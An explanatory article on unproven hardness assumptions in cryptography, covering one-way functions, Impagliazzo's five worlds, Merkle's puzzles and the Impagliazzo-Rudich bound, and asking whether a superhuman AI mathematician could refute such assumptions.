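# Unproven hardness assumptions in cryptography, and whether a superhuman mathematician could refute one

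## What a hardness assumption is and why cryptography needs one

Cryptography is the study of how to keep messages secret and show who sent them. Encryption uses a key to scramble a readable message into ciphertext, which only someone with the right key should be able to unscramble. Digital signatures use keys to show that a message came from a particular sender and wasn't altered on the way. Banking, messaging, software updates and almost every visit to a website depend on both.

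Nearly all of these methods are secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard, and nobody has proved that any of them is hard. A hardness assumption is an unproved claim that no algorithm can solve a given problem within a stated time with noticeable probability. Every deployed public-key scheme depends on such an assumption, according to *Measuring Cryptanalytic Effort* (2026), a study that AI models carried out under the cryptographer Matthew Green.

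### Trying every key

A key is a string of bits, commonly 128 or 256 of them. An attacker who intercepts a ciphertext can decrypt it with every possible key and keep any result that reads like a message. If the message is much longer than the key, usually only one result does. No cipher with short, reusable keys can prevent this search, and its designer can only make it take longer. There are 2^128 possible 128-bit keys, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a billion machines each testing a trillion keys a second would need about eleven billion years to try them all. But other attacks may be far faster than trying every key, so such a cipher is secure only if even the best possible attack takes too long.

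The one-time pad is the exception. Its key is a random string as long as the message, which the sender combines with the message bit by bit and never uses again. Trying every key is useless, because every possible message of that length turns up under exactly one key. The drawback is that the key must be so long, and Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that no other design avoids this. His theorem, as stated in lecture notes from Boston University, is that a perfectly secret scheme needs at least as many keys as there are messages. If there are fewer, an eavesdropper who decrypts a ciphertext under every key will find that some message never appears, and so learn that the sender did not send it.

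To exchange a gigabyte this way, two people must first share a gigabyte of key by some safe route. A shopper and a website that have never met have no practical way to do that. Diffie and Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) proposed that two strangers could instead agree on a key by talking in the open, provided that an eavesdropper would find it computationally infeasible to work out the key from their messages. Such public-key systems, unlike the one-time pad, can never be unconditionally secure, because an attacker who knows the public key can generate key pairs until one matches (lecture slides, *Public-Key Cryptography*).

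### One-way functions, trapdoors and reductions

The basic object is a function that is easy to compute and hard to undo. De Haan (2026), in *Average-case complexity and Impagliazzo’s Five Worlds*, gives the standard definition. A function f from bit strings to bit strings is one-way if

- some algorithm computes f(x) in time polynomial in the length of x, and
- for every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm M there is a negligible function ε such that, for every n and for x drawn uniformly from the n-bit strings, M finds from f(x) some x′ with f(x′) = f(x) with probability below ε(n).

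Negligible means smaller than 1/n^c for every constant c, once n is large enough. The x is random because a problem can have some very hard instances (worst-case hardness) and still be easy on almost all random ones. Keys are chosen at random, so cryptography needs average-case hardness. The words "every algorithm" include algorithms that nobody has thought of yet.

The definition must also give M the number n, written as n ones, as the course notes *Modern Cryptography* do. Otherwise a function with very short outputs would count as one-way merely because M had no time to output an answer.

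Real systems have fixed sizes, so a definition based on what happens as n grows does not apply to them. The notes *One-Way Functions* give the example of DES, an old cipher with 56-bit keys. The function that maps a key to the DES encryption of zero has a fixed input size. For such cases, cryptographers call a function (t, ε)-one-way if no algorithm running in time t inverts it with probability above ε.

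One-way functions are enough for encryption between people who already share a key. If they exist, de Haan notes, then n-bit keys can protect messages of length n^c for any constant c, in the sense that no efficient attacker can guess a bit of a random message with probability noticeably above one half. Whether they exist is open. (Russell Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities in 1995 into five "worlds", and in three of them there are no one-way functions.)

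Public-key encryption also requires a trapdoor, which is secret information that makes an otherwise hard inversion easy. In RSA, the best-known public-key system, the trapdoor is a pair of primes. Suppose the key's owner picks 5 and 11 and publishes their product, 55. Anyone can then encrypt the number 7 by cubing it and taking the remainder on division by 55, which is 13. Decrypting 13 means finding its cube root modulo 55. Someone who knows the primes can compute (5 − 1)(11 − 1) = 40, find that 3 × 27 leaves remainder 1 on division by 40, and raise 13 to the 27th power modulo 55 to get back 7. When the primes are a thousand bits each, nobody knows a practical way to find such cube roots on an ordinary computer without them.

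The proofs cryptographers can give are mostly reductions, which show that an efficient solver for one problem yields an efficient solver for another. *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography* describes the usual programme when an outright proof is out of reach, which is to look for the weakest assumption that suffices for the task, then prove the scheme secure if that assumption holds. The proof converts any efficient attack on the scheme into an efficient solver for the underlying problem. Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that how hard that problem is remains an open question. For RSA, even the reduction is missing. Factoring the public number breaks RSA, but nobody has shown that breaking RSA would let you factor that number.

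Engineers express the strength of a scheme as a security level. A level of k bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^k basic operations. According to ecdlp.live's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?*, the standard attack (Pollard's rho) takes about 2^128 operations on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, and about 2^192 on the larger P-384. *Measuring Cryptanalytic Effort* puts the work of breaking P-256 at about 2^69 times that of the largest such problem publicly solved. These margins are comfortable, but they apply only to known attacks, and the discovery of a better attack can suddenly lower a scheme's security level even if the scheme hasn't changed.

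### Four problems

The **factoring** problem is to find the two large primes whose product is a given number N. RSA's security depends on this problem being hard, and many of the certificates that identify websites and the signatures on software depend on RSA.

The **discrete logarithm problem** is to find the exponent x, given g and h = g^x in a finite group. In the finite-field version, the group consists of the nonzero elements of a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime, under multiplication. The original Diffie-Hellman key exchange and the signature scheme DSA rely on this version being hard. In the elliptic-curve version, the group consists of the points on a curve such as y² = x³ + ax + b over a finite field, with a geometric rule for adding points. The task is then to find how many copies of one given point add up to another.

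Elliptic curves allow much shorter keys, so most newer systems use them, with ECDH for key exchange and ECDSA and EdDSA for signatures. Bitcoin also uses elliptic curves. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes a December 2026 advisory in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for several of these systems in their inventories.

The **learning with errors (LWE)** problem is to recover a secret vector s of n numbers modulo q from many random vectors a, each published with the value of a·s + e modulo q, where e is a small random error. Without the errors, s could be found by elimination, the school method for solving linear equations. But elimination adds equations together, so the errors accumulate until they hide the answer. LWE is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and reductions relate its difficulty to the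 worst-case difficulty of other lattice problems.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the key-exchange and signature standards meant to withstand quantum computers, rely on the hardness of Module-LWE, a version of LWE with extra algebraic structure. Most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, as do Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

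**Decoding a random linear code.** A linear code is a set of bit strings closed under bitwise addition. Given a random code and one of its strings with a certain number of bits flipped, the problem is to find those bits. The 1978 McEliece cryptosystem relies on this problem being hard and on its own disguised code looking random. HQC, which the US standards institute NIST chose in 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM, relies on a version of the problem with a different code structure. Far fewer deployed systems depend on codes than on the other problems.

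### How fast is fast?

A hardness assumption is always relative to a running time. The last two columns of the table below express each running time as 2^k steps and give k for inputs of a thousand and a million bits. All hidden constants are set to one, and logarithms are base 2.

| Running time | Example | k at n = 1,000 | k at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, n^c | n^3 | 30 | 60 |
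| Quasi-polynomial, n^(polylog n) | n^(log n) | 99 | 397 |
| L(a), with a between 0 and 1 | 2^(n^(1/3) · (log n)^(2/3)) | 46 | 735 |
| Slightly subexponential, 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n / (log n)^(1/4)) | 563 | about 473,000 |
| Exponential, 2^(cn) | 2^n | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

L-notation comes from number theory. For a number N of n bits, L(a) stands for exp((c + o(1)) · (ln N)^a · (ln ln N)^(1−a)), where c is a positive constant and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as N grows. This is polynomial in n when a = 0 and exponential when a = 1. The number field sieve, the best known classical method for factoring large numbers, runs in L(1/3), which is why RSA keys must be thousands of bits long. The notation 2^(o(n)) is much looser, because it covers any running time whose exponent grows more slowly than n, even if only slightly.

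Researchers call both "subexponential", though the two differ greatly. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak news item by kjfriedo, reported that in October 2026 Akshima, Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum posted an algorithm for elliptic-curve discrete logarithms over a b-bit prime field with expected running time 2^(O(b / (log b)^(1/4))). The algorithm builds on the refutation that month of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some c above zero. The headline correctly calls the attacks subexponential. The algorithm belongs in the fourth row of the table, though a reader who knows the word from factoring will picture something like the third.

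The order of the rows holds only for large enough inputs. At a thousand bits, the quasi-polynomial example is slower than the L(1/3) one, and the constants that the table sets to one can be enormous. Anthropic, an AI company, found a quantum attack on certain module lattices that runs in time n^(O(log n)) when the number of components is fixed. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the resources it would need at the sizes used in practice "galactic".

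### Three things people call a break

An algorithm refutes a hardness assumption if it does what the assumption rules out, even if nobody could run it at real key sizes. The Bochum algorithm refutes the assumption that computing elliptic-curve discrete logarithms over prime fields takes exponential time. It does not refute the weaker assumption that computing them takes more than polynomial time.

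A practical break is an attack that recovers keys or forges signatures at deployed key sizes with computing power that somebody could obtain. Refuting a hardness assumption does not necessarily produce one. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, the engineer 菅野 (Satoru Kanno) applied a follow-up to the Bochum algorithm to P-256 and found that one enumeration step alone would take far more computation than all of Pollard's rho, so he saw no reason to change the security estimate of about 128 bits. A practical break can also come without a refutation. Researchers factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999, which showed that 512 bits were too few but did not show that factoring was easier than people had supposed.

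Systems can also fail when the mathematics is sound, for example because a programmer reuses a random number that had to be fresh or a device draws its keys from too small a pool. Sabotage can also make a system fail without refuting a hardness assumption, as when the NSA put a backdoor into a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). Such failures are a reason Ryan advises people not to rush to replace their lattice keys. He thinks those who do run a greater risk from their own mistakes than from the new attack.

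Outsiders can't always tell which of these has happened. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and that these lie in the underlying mathematics, which rules out faulty implementations. They didn't name an algorithm or say what resources an attack would need. Three days earlier, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, had inferred from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst drew a less confident conclusion from the same list, because earlier NSA guidance already preferred the larger curve, and neither of them could point to an attack.

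### The argument from unproved to broken

The case that a superhuman mathematician, most likely an AI, could bring down cryptography has four premises.

1. The assumptions are unproved.
2. Some of them may therefore be false.
3. If one is false, a strong enough mathematician could find the algorithm that refutes it.
4. That algorithm would work at real key sizes.

AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* argues that AI has a real chance of showing that every relevant algorithm is breakable, though it grants that breaking a particular one is much easier.

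No one has proved these assumptions, so they may be false. But we can't determine from the lack of a proof alone whether the chance of that is one in two or one in a billion. We need other evidence, chiefly the record of failed attempts to break these systems.

If an assumption is false, some algorithm refutes it, but that algorithm might be too long or too strange for anyone to find. For any single public key, there is a very short program that prints the matching private key, but this helps nobody because nobody knows which program it is. Finding a general method is a more reasonable hope, but the existence of one doesn't imply that a very good mathematician would find it. The elliptic-curve and lattice results of autumn 2026 show why real key sizes need a separate premise.

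Even a superhuman mathematician cannot refute a true assumption. If there is no fast algorithm for factoring, the most such a mathematician could do is prove that none exists. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported had, in their words, "always existed", and the AI models only revealed them.

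## Impagliazzo's five worlds

If someone proved that P ≠ NP, cryptographers still wouldn't know whether secure encryption with short keys is possible. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, described five "worlds" that differ in which NP problems are hard and in how much cryptography is possible. No one has proved that any of the five is not the world we live in.

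Impagliazzo explained the five worlds with a story about Gauss, who as a schoolboy is supposed to have added up the numbers from 1 to 100 almost at once. In his version, the teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge and looks for problems that Gauss can't solve in front of the class. Grouse has to present a solution afterwards that the class can check, so his problems must come from NP. Grouse plays the role of a cryptographer and Gauss that of an attacker.

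The worlds come from four statements, each of which implies the ones above it:

1. Some NP problem has no efficient algorithm. (Efficient means polynomial time, with random choices allowed. This is P ≠ NP in a slightly stronger form.)
2. Some NP problem is hard on average, on instances that an efficient algorithm can generate.
3. One-way functions exist.
4. Two strangers can agree on a secret over a public channel.

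Nobody has proved any of these statements, or that any of them implies the next. So there are five possibilities, ranging from none being true to all four being true.

| World | Condition | Grouse against Gauss | Cryptography that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or every NP problem has an efficient randomised algorithm | Gauss solves everything | None that needs a hard problem |
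| Heuristica | Some NP problem is hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average | Finding a hard problem takes Grouse about as long as solving it takes Gauss | None that needs a hard problem |
| Pessiland | Some NP problem is hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Grouse can stump Gauss but doesn't know the answer either | Almost none |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers can't agree on a secret in public | Grouse stumps Gauss and then presents the answer | Symmetric encryption and signatures |
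| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret in public | Grouse and a favourite pupil, talking in front of Gauss, choose a problem that only they can answer | Public-key encryption as well |

The one-time pad works in all five, since it needs no hard problem.

### What "easy on average" means

Under Leonid Levin's definition from the 1980s, a running time T is polynomial on average if, for some ε > 0, the average of T^ε over inputs of size n is O(n). A simpler definition would require the average of T itself to be polynomial, but then the result could depend on the kind of machine. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on every n-bit input except one, which takes 2^n steps. Its average is about n + 1. Moving the program to a slower kind of machine can square every running time, which raises the average to about 2^n. Levin's definition avoids this problem.

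Impagliazzo showed that this is equivalent to a condition that is easier to picture. For any δ, there must be an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, always either answers correctly or gives up, and gives up on at most a fraction δ of the inputs.

In Heuristica, NP problems are easy on average for every distribution that an efficient algorithm can sample. Hard instances exist, but they are hard to find. Grouse, a teacher, might need a week to find a problem that his student Gauss can't solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss can't solve in a month. Cryptography can't work in this world because a system's users would have to spend about as much effort as its attackers.

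### Why P = NP destroys every one-way function

Suppose that an efficient algorithm computes f, and that Gauss sees y = f(x) for some unknown n-bit string x. For any string of bits u, he can ask whether some n-bit string z begins with u and satisfies f(z) = y. This question is in NP, because anyone who has such a z can check it by computing f(z). If P = NP, an efficient algorithm answers all such questions, and Gauss can use it to find a z with f(z) = y, one bit at a time.

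1. He asks the question with u = 0. If the answer is yes, he writes down 0, and otherwise he writes down 1.
2. He adds a 0 to the bits he has and asks again. If the answer is no, he changes the new bit to 1.
3. He repeats this until he has n bits. They form a string x′ with f(x′) = y.

The method works on every output of every efficiently computable function, so no such function is one-way. It also breaks public-key encryption directly. Gauss takes f to be the procedure that turns random bits into a public key, finds bits that produce a given public key, and reruns the procedure on those bits to get a working private key.

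He needs only n questions, but each could take too many steps to answer. If the algorithm for NP problems took n^100 steps, a single question about a 128-bit key would take at least 128^100 = 2^700 steps, while trying every key takes only 2^128. Impagliazzo deliberately set such quantitative issues aside.

### Why P ≠ NP does not create one

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies every clause in a formula, where a clause is a condition such as "x or not y or z". It is NP-complete, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. So if P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm for 3-SAT fails on some formulas. A one-way function requires far more, because every efficient algorithm must fail to invert it on almost all random outputs.

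A function can be hard to invert in the worst case but trivial to invert on average. For example, let g take a 3-SAT formula and an assignment, and output the formula if the assignment satisfies it and "fail" otherwise. An efficient algorithm that always inverted g would solve 3-SAT, so none exists if P ≠ NP. Now suppose the formula is random, with n variables and 1,000n clauses. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, and all of them with probability (7/8)^(1000n). So g almost always outputs "fail", and almost any formula and assignment is a valid inverse of that output.

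Grouse might try to repair g by choosing the assignment first and then picking random clauses that it satisfies. The formula is then always satisfiable and he knows a solution, but Gauss can work it out from the clauses. Of the eight ways to place "not" in a clause on three given variables, the assignment rules out one. Any given variable appears in its true form in four of the remaining seven and in its false form in three. Each variable appears about 3,000 times, so about 1,714 of its appearances have the true form and 1,286 the false one. Gauss counts the appearances and gives each variable the value that makes its more common form true.

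With fewer clauses, the counts are less clear and the problem may be hard, but P ≠ NP doesn't determine whether it is. An instance built around a known solution can be easier than one chosen without a solution in mind.

### Problems that come with their answers

In Pessiland, unlike in Minicrypt, Grouse can easily generate hard problems but can't generate them together with their solutions. If he had an efficient procedure for turning random bits into a problem and its solution, the function from the bits to the problem would be easy to compute. Pessiland has no one-way functions, so Gauss could invert this one, recover suitable random bits, and run Grouse's procedure on them to get a solution. In Minicrypt, Grouse can use a one-way function f. He picks x, computes f(x), and asks Gauss for any string with the same value, already knowing that x is a solution.

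An artificial version of Pessiland makes this concrete. It uses an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers certain questions in one step. *Quantum Pessiland* (Chen, Morimae and Yamakawa, 2026) describes an oracle that Hoeteck Wee published in 2006. It contains a random permutation π of the n-bit strings, but it only answers questions of the form "is π(u) = v?". A second oracle solves every problem that an algorithm could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which removes all other sources of hardness. Anyone can pick a random v, which has exactly one matching u, but finding that u takes exponentially many guesses. Grouse can't pick u first and compute v from it, because nothing computes π(u) for him. So he can set the problem but has no better way to solve it than Gauss does.

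Cryptography needs problems with known answers because a legitimate user must be able to do something that an eavesdropper can't, and an answer nobody knows gives the user no such advantage.

### Attempts to rule worlds out

Ruling out both Heuristica and Pessiland would be a great advance, because the worst-case hardness of NP would then be enough for one-way functions. The natural way to rule out Heuristica is to find a reduction that solves any instance of an NP-complete problem by running an average-case solver on random-looking instances. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005), in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, showed that no such reduction can fix all its queries in advance unless the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes built on top of NP, collapses. Few researchers expect it to collapse.

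Shuichi Hirahara found a way around this obstacle in *Non-black-box Worst-case to Average-case Reductions within NP* (2018). A black-box reduction would work with any solver, whereas his reductions work only because the solver is an efficient program. They concern time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, written K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x within t steps. He showed that an efficient average-case algorithm for this measure gives an efficient algorithm that approximates it on every input. Proving that this approximation is NP-hard would rule out Heuristica.

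In 2021 Hirahara proved that if every problem in PH is easy on average, then every problem in PH has an algorithm that takes time 2^(O(n/log n)) on all inputs. To exclude Heuristica for PH, that bound would have to come down to polynomial. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, worked out exactly what is missing. They compare two problems in which an algorithm must recognise strings that have a program of length s running in time t. The strings it must reject are

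- in the standard version, those that have no program even slightly longer than s running in time polynomial in t, and
- in the mild version, those that have no such program running in time t plus a polynomial in n.

The mild version is harder because the algorithm must reject more strings. When the programs may use random bits and consult any problem in PH, the standard version is easy exactly when PH is easy on average, and the mild version is easy exactly when PH is easy in the worst case. Excluding Heuristica for PH therefore means showing that if the standard version is easy, the mild one is too. Goldberg and colleagues found an oracle relative to which only the standard version is easy. A proof would have to use methods that stop working when every program has access to an arbitrary oracle, so many familiar methods in the field would not be enough.

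The same measure also describes the border between Pessiland and Minicrypt. Liu and Pass (2020) proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that, for every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n with ε > 0, one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. Mildly hard means that for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t(x) wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the n-bit strings, for all large enough n. Approximating K^t is easy for most strings, because most have no description much shorter than themselves. Always guessing n gives an answer within d·log n of the truth on all but about a fraction 1/n^d of strings. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can do noticeably better.

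Liu and Pass build a one-way function from this hardness. The function takes a number ℓ and a string, runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ along with whatever the program printed. Anyone who could invert it could compute K^t(x) by trying to invert (1, x), then (2, x), and so on until one attempt succeeded. On a random input, the function outputs any given n-bit string x, paired with the length of its shortest program, with probability at least 2^(−n) divided by a polynomial. So an inverter that rarely fails on the function's outputs also rarely fails on random strings. The assumed hardness rules out an efficient inverter of this kind, so the function is weakly one-way, and a standard construction turns it into a fully one-way function.

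For the other direction, Liu and Pass start from a known construction that turns a one-way function into a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. The generator and seed together form a short program for the output, while a truly random string usually has no short program. An algorithm that always computed K^t correctly could therefore tell them apart. But an algorithm that is only usually correct might fail on exactly the generator's outputs. They avoid this problem with a generator that adds only O(log n) bits to its seed and keeps almost all of the seed's randomness, so it has too many different outputs for the errors to cover them all.

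Combining this theorem with Hirahara's reduction does not give one-way functions from worst-case hardness alone, because the reduction gives hardness only against algorithms that never err but may give up, while Liu and Pass need hardness against algorithms that sometimes err. Random 3-SAT with 1,000 clauses per variable illustrates the difference. An algorithm that always answers "unsatisfiable" is almost always right, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm that is never wrong and rarely gives up.

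Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) report in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that Liu and Pass have this year obtained a worst-case to average-case reduction for the exact problem when s is close to the length of the string, under a standard assumption about removing randomness from algorithms. But nobody has ruled out any of the five worlds, and Goldberg and colleagues still list which one we live in as an open question.

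### Quantum cryptography without one-way functions

The five worlds assume that honest users have ordinary computers. If they have quantum computers, some cryptography might survive even without one-way functions. Kretschmer (2021), in *Quantum Pseudorandomness and Classical Complexity*, constructed an oracle relative to which quantum computers can solve every problem in QMA, a quantum analogue of NP, but pseudorandom states still exist. These are quantum states that someone with a key can prepare quickly but that no efficient attacker can tell from random states, even with many copies. A solver for NP or QMA takes a string of bits as input, and an attacker holding an unknown quantum state has no such string to give it.

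Kretschmer's oracle is quantum, and *Quantum Cryptography in Algorithmica* (2022) points out that this is weaker evidence than a classical oracle would provide. In *Quantum-Computable One-Way Functions without One-Way Functions*, Kretschmer, Qian and Tal (2024) found a classical oracle relative to which P = NP, yet quantum computers can run a trapdoor function that no efficient attacker can invert. They hid each bit of the function behind a problem that quantum computers can solve and algorithms for PH can't. Keys and messages consist of ordinary bits, so users would need quantum computers but no quantum network. They describe this as a world where classical computers are in Algorithmica and quantum computers are in Cryptomania.

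Results from this autumn go further. *Quantum Cryptomania with Classical Communication without One-Way Functions* (Barhoush and Behera, 2026) gives an oracle relative to which public-key encryption with classical keys and ciphertexts exists but one-way functions do not, even those that need a quantum computer to evaluate. *Classical Oracle Separation of QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy and Quantum Cryptography* (Cakan, 2026) gives a classical oracle relative to which quantum computers have no computational advantage, yet public-key encryption still exists with a quantum state as the decryption key. The situation could also be worse for cryptography, since Chen and colleagues constructed oracles relative to which NP is hard on average and almost no quantum cryptography exists.

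Real software can't call an oracle, and real constructions have been hard to find. Hamiltonian phase states were a leading candidate for pseudorandom states that don't need one-way functions. Gulati, Khurana and Tomer (2026) proved in *How Not to Build Microcrypt* that if these states are secure, then one-way functions exist. Quantum key distribution already works without assuming that any problem is hard. Two people agree on a key by sending quantum states, and they can detect an eavesdropper because measuring the states disturbs them. Its security follows from the laws of quantum physics, so no new algorithm could break it. But it needs hardware that can send and measure such states, and the two people usually have to share a short secret beforehand to confirm that they are talking to each other.

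### How much damage a refutation would do

Which of the five worlds we live in is a mathematical fact that no discovery can change. Impagliazzo assumed that the inhabitants of each world know every algorithm that exists there, but real people don't. If P = NP and nobody has found the algorithm, encryption may keep working for centuries. A superhuman mathematician threatens cryptography because it might find algorithms that people haven't.

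An efficient factoring algorithm would break RSA and cause enormous harm, but it wouldn't show that we live outside Cryptomania. A single secure scheme is enough for Cryptomania, and schemes based on learning with errors or on decoding random codes would still be candidates. The position looked worse in 1995. Impagliazzo counted only variants of RSA, Rabin's system and Diffie-Hellman as secure public-key systems, and warned that if both factoring and discrete logarithms became easy there would be no candidate left. (His list omitted McEliece's code-based system, then seventeen years old.)

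To show that Cryptomania is not our world, the mathematician would have to break every possible method of agreeing on a secret in public, including those not yet invented. If one-way functions still existed, we would be in Minicrypt. A browser could still check a website's signature, but the two couldn't set up an encrypted connection unless they already shared a key or each shared one with a trusted third party. Encrypted disks would be safe, as would messages between people who had exchanged keys in person.

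Losing one-way functions as well would end nearly all cryptography except the one-time pad and quantum key distribution. A single algorithm could rule them out, because Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any function is. As Liu and Pass describe it, the function reads the start of its input as a short program and runs that program on the rest. If some one-way function exists, a random input will contain its program often enough to make Levin's function hard to invert. An algorithm that inverts Levin's function would therefore leave us in Pessiland, Heuristica or Algorithmica. The difference between these worlds hardly matters for cryptography, but it matters a great deal for mathematics, because in Algorithmica computers could find a proof of any theorem in time roughly proportional to the proof's length.

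The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 leaves all five worlds possible. The worlds are defined by what algorithms can do in polynomial time, and a running time of 2^(o(n)) can be far longer. P ≠ NP is a weaker claim than the hypothesis and may well be true. The hypothesis also concerned the hardest formulas, so refuting it doesn't settle whether NP problems are hard on average or whether one-way functions exist. Some partial results against Heuristica assumed the hypothesis and are now unsupported, but none had ruled that world out.

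## Why public-key encryption needs more than a one-way function

People living in Minicrypt, Impagliazzo's world with one-way functions but no public-key encryption, would still have most of cryptography. Barak (2017), in *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography*, lists what researchers have managed to build from an arbitrary one-way function:

- pseudorandom generators and pseudorandom functions, which give encryption between people who share a key
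- message authentication codes, which let those people check that nobody altered a message
- digital signatures
- commitments, which let someone fix a choice now and reveal it later
- zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a sceptic that an NP problem has a solution without revealing it.

Signatures are on this list even though they have public keys, because a signer never has to invert anything. To sign a single bit, she can pick two random strings x₀ and x₁, publish f(x₀) and f(x₁), and later reveal x₀ to sign a 0 or x₁ to sign a 1. She only reveals a string she chose herself, while a forger would have to invert f. The recipient of an encrypted message has to recover what another person chose, which is much harder to arrange.

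Nobody knows how to build public-key encryption, or even key agreement, from an arbitrary one-way function. Key agreement lets two strangers establish a shared secret while communicating in public. It is closely related to public-key encryption because, as Barak notes, the first message of a two-message key agreement can serve as a public key.

### Merkle's puzzles

In a 1974 course project at Berkeley, Ralph Merkle found a partial solution that needs only an ordinary cipher. Merkle (1978), in *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels*, defines a puzzle as a message encrypted under a deliberately short key, so that anyone can read it by trying every key. Suppose Alice and Bob want to agree on a secret and use puzzles with 30-bit keys.

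1. Alice makes 2^30 puzzles, about a billion. Each contains a random serial number, a fresh 128-bit key, and a fixed text that shows a solver when he has found the right short key.
2. She sends them all to Bob. He picks one at random and tries short keys until it opens, which takes about 2^29 attempts on average.
3. Bob sends back the serial number. Alice looks up which 128-bit key went with it, and they use that key from then on.

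Eve, who is eavesdropping, sees the serial number but can't tell which puzzle it came from. She has to open puzzles until she finds it. On average she opens 2^29 puzzles with 2^29 attempts at each, or 2^58 attempts in total. In general, Alice and Bob do about n steps and Eve does about n².

This gap is too small. A machine that tests a trillion keys a second would do Bob's work in half a millisecond and Eve's in a little over three days. With a thousand such machines, Eve would need about five minutes. To force her to make 2^128 attempts, Alice would have to make about 2^65 puzzles, which would take one machine more than a year. At 48 bytes each, the puzzles would fill nearly two billion terabytes. Alice and Bob must do 41 per cent more work to double Eve's, whereas an ordinary cipher needs only one extra bit of key, which adds almost nothing to the users' work.

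According to *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* (2021), a quadratic gap could be good enough on modern computers, but Merkle's scheme is probably still impractical because the traffic grows about as fast as the number of steps. Faster computers help the users, because if everyone's machines become a thousand times faster, Alice and Bob can make n a thousand times larger, and Eve's attack takes a thousand times longer. For this reason, Barak and Mahmoody suggest in *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal* (2008) that people might turn to such schemes if the algebraic ones failed. But a quantum computer would eliminate the gap in Merkle's own scheme, since Eve could use it to find the key in about n steps.

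Merkle conjectured that some method would give an exponential gap between the honest parties' work and an eavesdropper's. Diffie-Hellman and RSA soon offered gaps that people believed were enormous, but they relied on particular functions from number theory. It was still unknown whether a cleverer protocol could achieve such a gap with an arbitrary one-way function.

### How Eve finds what Alice and Bob share

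In *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations* (1990), Impagliazzo and Rudich gave strong evidence that standard methods can't prove that a one-way function is enough for public-key encryption. They replaced the one-way function with a random oracle, which is like a huge public table of random answers that anyone can look up one entry at a time. The only way to find an entry with a given answer is to keep looking, so the table is an ideal one-way function. They then made all other computation easy by assuming that P = NP. Any security must therefore come from the table, and we can measure the work of Eve, the eavesdropper, by the number of entries she looks up.

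Without the table, Eve always wins, because P = NP lets her pick a random run of Alice's program that would have produced Alice's side of the conversation. Bob knows nothing about Alice beyond the conversation, so to him Alice's real run is also a random choice among the runs that fit. So Eve's key matches Bob's exactly as often as Alice's does.

The table lets Alice and Bob share a secret without sending it, because they may both have looked up the same entry. In another version of Merkle's scheme, Alice and Bob each look up ten million random entries out of a trillion and publish the answers but not the positions. They will have about a hundred entries in common, and the position of the first one is their key. Eve sees the matching answer but has to search about half the table to find its position.

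To break an arbitrary protocol, Eve tries to look up every entry that both Alice and Bob look up. After each message, she

1. invents a run of the sender's program that fits the conversation and the entries she has seen, making up random answers for all other entries,
2. looks up in the real table every entry that the invented run used, and
3. repeats this many times.

Suppose Alice and Bob each look up n entries. If the chance that Bob has already looked up Alice's next entry is at least 1/(10n), that entry should appear in at least one in 10n of Eve's invented Bobs. After inventing 1000n·log n Bobs, she has almost certainly seen it. If the chance is smaller, she can ignore it, because the total chance of such a miss over n rounds is at most 1/10. Impagliazzo and Rudich have Alice and Bob finish by looking up the key, so Eve ends with a fairly short list that contains it.

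This argument assumes that Alice knows no more about Bob than Eve does, which isn't quite true. Even the fact that Eve hasn't yet missed a shared entry makes Alice's run and Bob's dependent. Impagliazzo and Rudich dealt with this by having Eve make more lookups, and their general bound on her lookups was O(n^6 log n).

That bound still allowed for a useful scheme. Barak and Mahmoody give the example of a protocol that takes its users 10^9 operations and Eve 10^54. They then ruled out such protocols by proving that O(n²) lookups are always enough for Eve. Their Eve looks up an entry only if, given what she knows, the probability that Alice or Bob used it is above 1/(100n). Alice and Bob use at most 2n entries between them, so these probabilities add up to at most 2n, and no more than 200n² entries can qualify at any one time. The full proof also has to deal with the probabilities changing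 as Eve learns more. The O(n²) bound matches Merkle's scheme up to a constant factor, so no scheme that uses a random oracle alone can do substantially better than his.

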